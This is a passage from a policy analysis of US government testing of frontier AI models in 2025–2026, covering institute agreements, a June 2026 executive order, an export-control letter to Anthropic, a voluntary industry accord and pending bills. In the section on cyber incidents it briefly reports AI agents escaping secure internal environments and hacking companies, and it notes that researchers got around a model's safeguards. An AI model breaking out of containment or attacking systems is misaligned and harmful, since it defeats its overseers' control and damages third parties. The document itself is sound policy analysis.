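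In several respects, these agreements give the government more than the testing clause for federal land would have. They provide for testing before release, and the institute can ask for a model that a company trains and runs entirely on private land. The developer also signs the agreement directly, rather than leaving it to a landlord. But a developer that stops cooperating does not risk losing a lease, and the institute has announced no other penalty.

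### More than 40 evaluations

NIST reported on May 5 that the institute had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That total may include assessments after release and other research, because the preceding sentence in the announcement covers these as well as testing before release. It may also exceed the number of models tested, since the institute could have tested one model's hacking and biology skills separately, or repeated a test after the company strengthened the safeguards.

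The words "to date" suggest that the total includes tests under Biden. Forty evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements would be about two a month. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements in that period, and 20 evaluations for each would probably mean that some models were tested several times. The institute may also have tested models from other companies before it announced agreements with them. It can evaluate Chinese open models without their developers' help, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the total includes those evaluations.

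Two evaluations a month is a respectable pace for such a small center. But without a list of the models or the length of each test, it is unclear whether the center examined every important American model, or any of them thoroughly.

### The June 2026 testing order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals mostly with defending computer systems, but Section 3 provides for testing AI models. The institute had announced agreements for pre-deployment evaluations a month earlier, although the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called Section 3 the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations. The president's own instruction to test models and NSA's leading role were new.

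#### How a model becomes "covered"

The order applies to "covered frontier models". The text published by the White House bases coverage on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than the computing power used to train it. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models against benchmarks and to set a threshold for coverage. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others.

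A test of ability can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

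The order also leaves out dangers unrelated to hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen if the model's cyber capabilities fell below the threshold. The institute could still test that model under an agreement with its developer, because the terms of these agreements are not limited to cyberattacks.

#### The review period

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier one. Under the framework the order calls for, the developer could ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would together choose these partners, which might include banks and utilities. Those organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before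 criminals had anything as good.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government had the full 30 days and the partners then had the model for a month before its public release, the government would have first seen it about 60 days before that release. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

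An earlier draft allowed 90 days but was otherwise very similar, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. Trump had been expected to sign that draft on May 21. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft only hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

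Shortening the review mattered commercially. A 90-day review would have taken up most of the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The shorter review also gives evaluators less time.

#### The ban on licensing

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* highlights this provision and contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". Biden's land clause was not a licensing rule either, since a company could avoid it by building elsewhere.

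The provision prevents officials from using section 3 as authority to require licenses. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter, which applied only to Anthropic, as an "is-informed letter". The department uses these to tell a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national access to the models, even one of its own employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not block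 only foreign nationals at short notice, and Kahn (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone late that day.

The letter followed a test by Amazon researchers, not the government. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarized in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

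The department relaxed the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of June 26, also to Anthropic, that restored Mythos 5 to approved organizations and to the company's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Anthropic announced that it was restoring global access, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic had made three commitments, which DW lists from a letter that Reuters had seen:

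- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to report malicious activity to the government;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.

Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

The commitment on future models comes close to a testing condition, because Anthropic promised cooperation in return for being able to distribute its products again. It is unclear whether the "protocols" include government evaluations, but procedures for releasing dangerous models would presumably require some way to assess how dangerous they are.

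#### How voluntary testing is

The letter is weaker evidence of compulsion than it first appears, because Anthropic already had a testing agreement and Lutnick did not accuse it of refusing a test. According to the administration's account in Axios, the company had failed to respond seriously to a reported weakness. There is no public example of the government penalizing a developer for declining an evaluation.

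Even so, after June 12 every developer knew that the Commerce Secretary could take a new model off the market within a day. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* concluded that the letter had in effect created a licensing regime that might eventually reach other companies. On June 26 another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at its request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names the government knew. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was probably OpenAI, which had complained that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable. The developer called the limited release a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process.

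The legal basis for this threat is uncertain. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but the suit may have lost much of its purpose when the department lifted the controls.

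If courts accept the department's reading, export controls would apply directly to the developer, unlike a lease penalty, which falls mainly on the landlord. But export controls are also imprecise. The June letter cut off American users it did not mention, along with organizations in allied countries that had used the models to defend their networks.

A developer can therefore still refuse to submit a model without breaking any law that requires testing. But refusing is risky because the government could use its other powers if it came to distrust the model, and nobody outside the government knows exactly when it would use them.

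### An unpublished framework

Days before the order's deadline for the voluntary framework, companies still did not know how reviews would work or what counted as a frontier model. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, also listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question. The administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House planned to discuss it with companies on August 4.

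Three people familiar with the policy, cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), said the framework would focus on the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of a model's offensive cyber capabilities.

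Early testing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back published weights. There is a case for exempting them, since they were less capable than the best closed models, and many came from small firms or from China, where developers had no reason to submit them to NSA. But if an American open-weight model passed the cyber threshold, the exemption would leave an agreement between its developer and the institute as the only announced route to an early test.

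CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. A coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for its release. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helped the large companies, because they had read the rules and most open-source developers had not. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress criticized the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc".

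Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that had them could prepare a model for the test. They have less reason to hide the rest of the framework, and a startup may not currently know how to volunteer. Officials could publish how a company requests a review, how long reviews usually take and what happens when a model is covered, without helping anyone defeat the benchmark.

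### American tests before British ones

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this account to Politico. The request concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on September 22. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

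This was a marked change from 2024, when the two institutes published joint reports on the same companies' models. The British institute could presumably still use the commercial versions after September 22, like any other customer, but it would have missed the earlier access and any versions with weaker safeguards.

The official's remark also suggests that US testing had become routine, since an agency would have little reason to ask to go first unless it expected to test the model. However, it is unclear which agency did the testing, how long it took or whether it had finished when the companies released the models. The US government publishes neither its framework nor a list of the models it has tested, so the delay to British testing was easier to observe than any American test.

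### The September accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls, independent audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

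The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

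Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, so these audits are not government testing. None of the published commitments requires the auditor to report to a federal agency. In this respect, the accord gives officials less information than the reporting duty in the 2023 AI order did.

| Arrangement | Who examines the models | Subject | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the institute, 2024 and 2026 | The institute, with other agencies | National-security capabilities and risks | None announced |
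| Framework under the June 2026 order | Federal agencies; NSA decides which models count | Hacking skills | None in the order; the framework itself is unpublished |
| Anthropic's commitments, June 2026 | Not specified | Security risks and protocols, including for future models | The Commerce Department can restrict the models again |
| September 2026 accord | Auditors that the companies hire | Model safety and internal controls | None; no enforcement |

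Microsoft has a testing agreement with the institute but was not one of the six signatories of the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with announced testing agreements in May.

### Why testing grew after the testing clause disappeared

The administration revoked the testing condition for federal land in July 2025, but ten months later it had testing agreements with three more companies. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts different timing and content for the tests.

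| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New cyber capabilities and incidents | Testing grows soon after a model or an attack reveals a new danger, and concentrates on that danger |
| A national-security case that both parties accept | Tests for weapons and cyberattacks survive a change of president, while tests for other harms fade |
| Developers' own interest | Companies take part before anyone compels them, and press for short, predictable reviews |
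| Continuity of staff and agreements | Testing continues without a break at the same companies, and the institute leads any expansion |

#### New cyber capabilities and incidents

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by June Anthropic credited the model with finding thousands of vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously, according to Axios. On May 4, the day before the institute announced its agreements, news broke that the administration was considering new oversight of AI models. Trump signed the testing order four weeks later.

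The order's content fits this sequence well. It covers only cyber capabilities and gives the Treasury a leading role, which makes sense if officials were worried about banks but would be a strange choice for testing AI models in general.

The best-known incidents happened in July, too late to explain the order. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These attacks are a better explanation for the September accord. The controls due in January are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A review shortly before release would not necessarily have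 prevented the July attacks, because the companies were already using the agents internally.

New capabilities cannot explain why testing survived 2025, because the AI Action Plan recommended evaluating frontier models nine months before Anthropic previewed Mythos. It is also unclear whether Mythos prompted the May agreements. They cover more than hacking, and three large companies may have needed more than a month to negotiate them, which would mean talks began before the preview.

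#### A national-security case that both parties accept

The national-security explanation accounts for what the government tests. Biden's October 2024 memorandum, the Action Plan and the June order all treat dangerous models as a security problem, while the institute's mission no longer includes individual rights. The White House could also defend the June order as a security measure while criticizing Biden's approach as regulation.

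A shared concern with national security does not explain the timing. The same argument was available in January 2025, but the administration did not announce more testing agreements until May 2026. The land clause also did not survive, although it gave national security as a reason for testing. The shared concern probably made testing acceptable to the new administration without giving it a reason to expand testing in any particular month.

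#### Developers' own interest

Companies benefit from testing. Government specialists may find flaws that company staff missed, and some can check answers about weapons against classified information. A developer with a good record of cooperation can also argue that mandatory rules are unnecessary. The clearest evidence that companies value these benefits is that OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements through 2025, when they could probably have left with few consequences.

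The companies' reactions in 2026 are also consistent with accepting testing but wanting to know how long it will take. OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the June order as "an important step forward", but the company objected to reviews that it considered unsustainable. Anthropic discussed a formal framework with officials. There is also some evidence that companies were protecting their sales, since Tucker reports that they were proposing ideas to keep federal contracts coming.

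After the June 12 letter, cooperation is much weaker evidence of what companies want, because a developer that values government testing and one that fears an export restriction would both hand over their models. The May agreements are also imperfect evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed them before the letter, but the May 4 reports had mentioned possible preclearance of new models, and the companies may have heard about the plan earlier.

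#### Continuity of staff and agreements

Continuity between administrations explains what happened in 2025 better than what happened in 2026. In 2025, the institute revised its agreements with the same two companies instead of starting over, and it kept using the interagency taskforce. Its count of more than 40 evaluations apparently includes work from both administrations. This work continued as directors changed, so the agreements and working routines seem to have mattered more than any one person.

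The institute signed the three new agreements, but the June order gave the main decisions to NSA and a consulting role to NIST, the institute's parent. The order did not mention the institute by name. An expansion driven by the institute should have left it fully in charge, so the people who wrote the order were evidently not just extending an existing program.

#### How far the dates separate the explanations

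The survival of testing in 2025 and its growth in 2026 are easier to understand as separate events. Existing agreements and the developers' interest in keeping them are enough to explain why testing survived. The record does not show which mattered more, because either would be a reason to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to stay. New cyber capabilities best explain the growth, given the timing and content of the June order, though it is less certain that they explain the May agreements.

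The start date of negotiations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI has not been published, nor have the dates of the 40 evaluations. If the negotiations began in 2025, Mythos cannot have prompted them. A steady pace of evaluations since 2024 would suggest continuity, while a jump in April 2026 would suggest that officials were reacting to what the new models could do.

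## Proposals to write model testing into law

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would establish the testing institute, or model testing itself, in law. None had passed into law by early December 2026. The bills that would make the institute permanent would keep its testing voluntary. The bills that would require developers to submit models to the government assign the testing to the Energy Department or the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. None of the bills appears to make testing a condition of using federal land or computers.

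| Bill | Main sponsors | Latest known status | Is testing required? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D) | Approved by the House Science Committee, June 2026 | No | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Draft for comment, June 2026 | Large developers must hire private auditors; government tests stay voluntary | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 |
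| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced July 2026 | Independent audits, depending on the developer's size | Unclear |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Revived February 2026 | No | Unclear |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced September 2025 | Yes, by the Energy Department | Unclear |
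| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Introduced September 2026 | Yes, by NSA | Unclear |

### Bills to make the institute permanent

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would establish the institute by law within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

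The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text members worked from, would require the center's director to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers. The tests would cover risks to national or economic security and could be classified, so the center could lead the nuclear evaluations that its current mission leaves to other agencies. The White House would also have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. This rule would have made it hard for officials to leave the center out of the work on the June 2026 testing order.

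The bill gives the center no power to regulate. It also forbids any government from using information that a developer gives the center as a basis for regulating the developer's related activities. It is unclear whether this ban would cover the center's own test results. If it did, the Commerce Department could not use them to justify an export restriction like the one it placed on Anthropic. The ban would probably lead companies to share more, but it would also limit how officials could act on what they learned.

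Members disagreed mainly about money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, double the center's fiscal 2026 budget. Obernolte has estimated that the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At the committee meeting, he called the bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount. The chairman, Brian Babin, thought the center might need even more but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

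The House Science Committee did widen the center's duties to include work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. It adopted these additions by voice vote, according to its record of amendments. They would partly fill a gap in the center's 2025 mission statement, which had not named autonomous American models as a risk to test for.

Obernolte is also leading a broader proposal with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American AI Act, published on June 4, 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years, as FedScoop reported. The center would certify private auditors, and large frontier developers would have to hire one and give it enough access to check their safety procedures. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the auditors would report to the center. The voluntary September accord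 has no such requirement.

The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought this provision made it worse than no law. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft for their own reasons (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

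Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young have been trying to pass the Future of AI Innovation Act since 2024. Its current version would create a center at NIST to develop voluntary standards and evaluation tools. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) adds that the bill would set up testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out new technology, with the national laboratories. NIST could also keep hiring technical experts under special rules until 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in the spring, would also establish the center by law.

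### Bills to require testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, two months after Trump revoked the testing condition for federal land. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department program before putting them on the market. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the 2023 AI order. Because it selects models by compute, it would apply wherever the developer trained them.

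The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and a developer that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year of refusing to comply would cost at least $365 million. That would ruin a startup, but a company that rents gigawatts of data center capacity could probably pay it. The program would also examine threats to civil liberties and labor protections, which the institute no longer covers.

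The American AI Security Act has a narrower purpose. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on September 18, 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The bill would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release to find out whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would turn the main idea of the June order into a legal duty and extend it beyond hacking. Mills also mentions a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn to require outside audits.

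In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating AI safety legislation, prompted largely by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI might cause human extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

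The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 already requires intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI models they use, including publicly available ones such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The act also created a Pentagon committee on future AI. These provisions cover the government's own use of AI, so a developer could avoid them by not selling to the agencies.

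The annual defense act would still be a good place for a lease condition. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. The Senate's version for fiscal 2027, *S. 4784* (2026), covers military construction and the Energy Department's defense work as well as the armed forces, so the committees that write the act oversee much of the land where the government wants data centers.

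### What the midterms change

Reuters described the November 2026 midterms as a Democratic victory. A new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, and H.R. 9363 would lose the benefit of its unanimous committee vote.

With a House majority, Democrats would choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. LaCasse reports that before the election they were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, though members of existing committees might not want to share their authority. Such a committee could demand the testing agreements, a list of completed evaluations or the unpublished framework under the June order. Even without a new law, Congress might learn whether the government is testing American models regularly.

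Trump remains president until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he still opposed regulation. A bill for voluntary testing has better prospects, since it would fit his AI Action Plan, and his science adviser has told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources. Overriding state laws may become harder, because Democrats will probably ask for stronger federal rules in return.

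### Whether to make testing permanent

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants Congress to protect the center from the next change of government. On March 31, 2026, the institute published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, in which Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood recommend giving the center $50 to $100 million a year and a mandate that leaves room for new tasks. They estimate that it has only 20 to 30 full-time employees. They also want the law to bar the center from diversity, equity and inclusion work, which they fear a later administration would impose.

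Salvador and colleagues admit that the center has not done any such work. They are concerned because Biden's October 2024 memorandum told it to offer voluntary tests for discrimination and bias, among other things. A Democrat might instead worry that a later Republican administration will stop testing for weapons and cyberattacks. Both could support a law that keeps the security tests, but the proposed ban shows how protecting an institution can turn into protecting one party's view of what it should do.

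Making the office permanent could also have practical benefits. Experienced researchers may hesitate to join an office that a secretary could close with a memo, and companies may hesitate to share unreleased models with it. Salvador and colleagues note that federal pay tops out around $250,000, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Job security would not close that gap, but it would remove another reason to turn down an offer.

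An opponent could answer that elected governments should be free to change policy. Trump campaigned on revoking Biden's AI policies and won, so he had a good claim to revoke the January 2025 infrastructure order. A statute that 41 senators can protect from repeal might keep a program going after most voters and their representatives have turned against it.

Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and a statute needs broader agreement than an order signed six days before a president leaves office. Congress can also make a statute easier to reconsider by giving it an expiry date. H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment unless lawmakers renewed it, so keeping the center would require another majority vote. In the meantime, a new president could still choose the center's director and priorities.

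Opponents are also right that fixed tests become outdated quickly. Officials would learn little about the models of 2026 from tests that challenged those of 2023, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

A law can require testing without specifying the tests. H.R. 9363 would give the center 180 days to define the covered systems, based on their characteristics and capabilities, and let it update the definition later. That discretion would also let a reluctant director adopt a definition that covered almost no systems. Congress could limit this risk by naming a few dangers that the definition must always include, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving the testing methods to the scientists.

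The hardest objection to answer is that voluntary access already works. Five developers had agreed to testing by May 2026, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. A willing developer can explain where it suspects a problem, but may have its lawyers work out the least it must do if cooperation is required. Sweeping mandates could damage a relationship that has lasted through a change of administration.

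This is a good argument against a badly designed mandate, but a weaker one against H.R. 9363, which would keep testing voluntary and mainly preserve the office that does it. Voluntary access also leaves out developers that decline, and they may need testing most. OpenAI evidently considers voluntary arrangements insufficient, because in September it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. It may have wanted to bind its competitors or replace a patchwork of state laws, but those motives would not make the requirements less useful.

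Fixing some weaknesses of the current system may not require a new statute. The June order lets the NSA director both help set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centers do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

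An administration could adopt both ideas by itself, and sooner than Congress could pass a law. Independent assessors might also make testing somewhat more durable, because they would keep their staff and records when political appointees left. But the next administration could just as easily stop asking for their assessments.

### How a testing law could fail while still in force

Under any of the current bills, Congress could still close the testing institute by cutting off its funding. An authorization only sets how much Congress may spend, and the money comes from separate appropriations, which lawmakers renegotiate every year. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised lawmakers on science and technology since the early 1970s, closed this way in 1995 after a new Republican majority stopped funding it. Congress never repealed the law that established the office.

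Vacant posts can have a similar effect. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to open investigations or punish violations. It had fewer than four for all but about a month between September 2019 and December 2020, though election law remained in force. H.R. 9363 assigns nearly every duty to a single director and sets no penalty if the secretary misses the three-month deadline for appointing one. However, a single director is easier to replace than a commission, and an acting director can do most of the work.

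Even a funded and fully staffed agency may do little if the law leaves too much to its judgment. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require companies to test chemicals, but usually only after it had found some evidence of risk or widespread exposure. The agency often needed the tests to get that evidence. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

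H.R. 9363 leaves much to the center's judgment. It requires evaluations of American and foreign systems but does not set a number, a schedule or a minimum depth. A director could comply by running a few short tests on models that companies had already released. Publication is optional, and the annual report to Congress must cover the budget, goals, staffing and international competition but need not list the evaluations. Lawmakers therefore might not learn from it whether anyone had tested the latest American models. Requiring the center to give the oversight committees a confidential list of evaluations would fix this with little burden on companies.

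### What a statutory condition on federal leases would need

A lease condition could be a compromise if Congress will not require testing everywhere. Companies that dislike testing could build on private land, and those that want a federal site would know the terms before they bid. The statute would have to settle several points that Biden's order left to negotiation:

| Subject | Possible rule | Problem it would address |
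|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The landlord, and any developer that uses more than a set share of the site's computing power | The tenant may only own the building |
| Which models | Those that pass a capability screen, updated yearly, wherever the developer trained them | A developer could keep its riskiest model off the site |
| When | Before public release, and before extensive use inside the company | Agents can cause harm before release |
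| Access | The version for sale and one with reduced safeguards | Safeguards can hide what a model can do |
| Who tests | The institute, or an approved laboratory if it does not start within 30 days | The institute may lack staff or willingness |
| Money | Fees paid by the developer into a fund reserved for testing | Congress or an agency could cut the budget |
| A dangerous result | A fixed period to reduce the risk and test again before release | A test alone does not require anyone to act |
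| Waivers | Written reasons, sent to Congress before they take effect | Officials could quietly give up the right to test |

The fund would have to be available without a new appropriation each year, or Congress could still block the money. A condition reliable enough to meet this list would also demand more of tenants than Biden's clause, which asked for little more than a promise to cooperate. Companies might have accepted that clause for a site with good power lines. A rule that covered all of a developer's models and could delay their release would make many developers choose private land. Congress could ask for less, for instance by covering only models trained or run at the site, but developers could then avoid the rule more easily.

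A new law would also probably come too late for the leases in Ohio and Kentucky that the Energy Department was already completing in August 2026. If Congress imposed testing on tenants that had already signed, they might sue for damages, depending on their leases' terms on changes in the law. Congress could instead apply the condition to new leases and to any extension or amendment of an old one. Large campuses take years to build, and developers often ask later for more land, a longer term or permission to bring in another customer, and the government could ask for testing each time.
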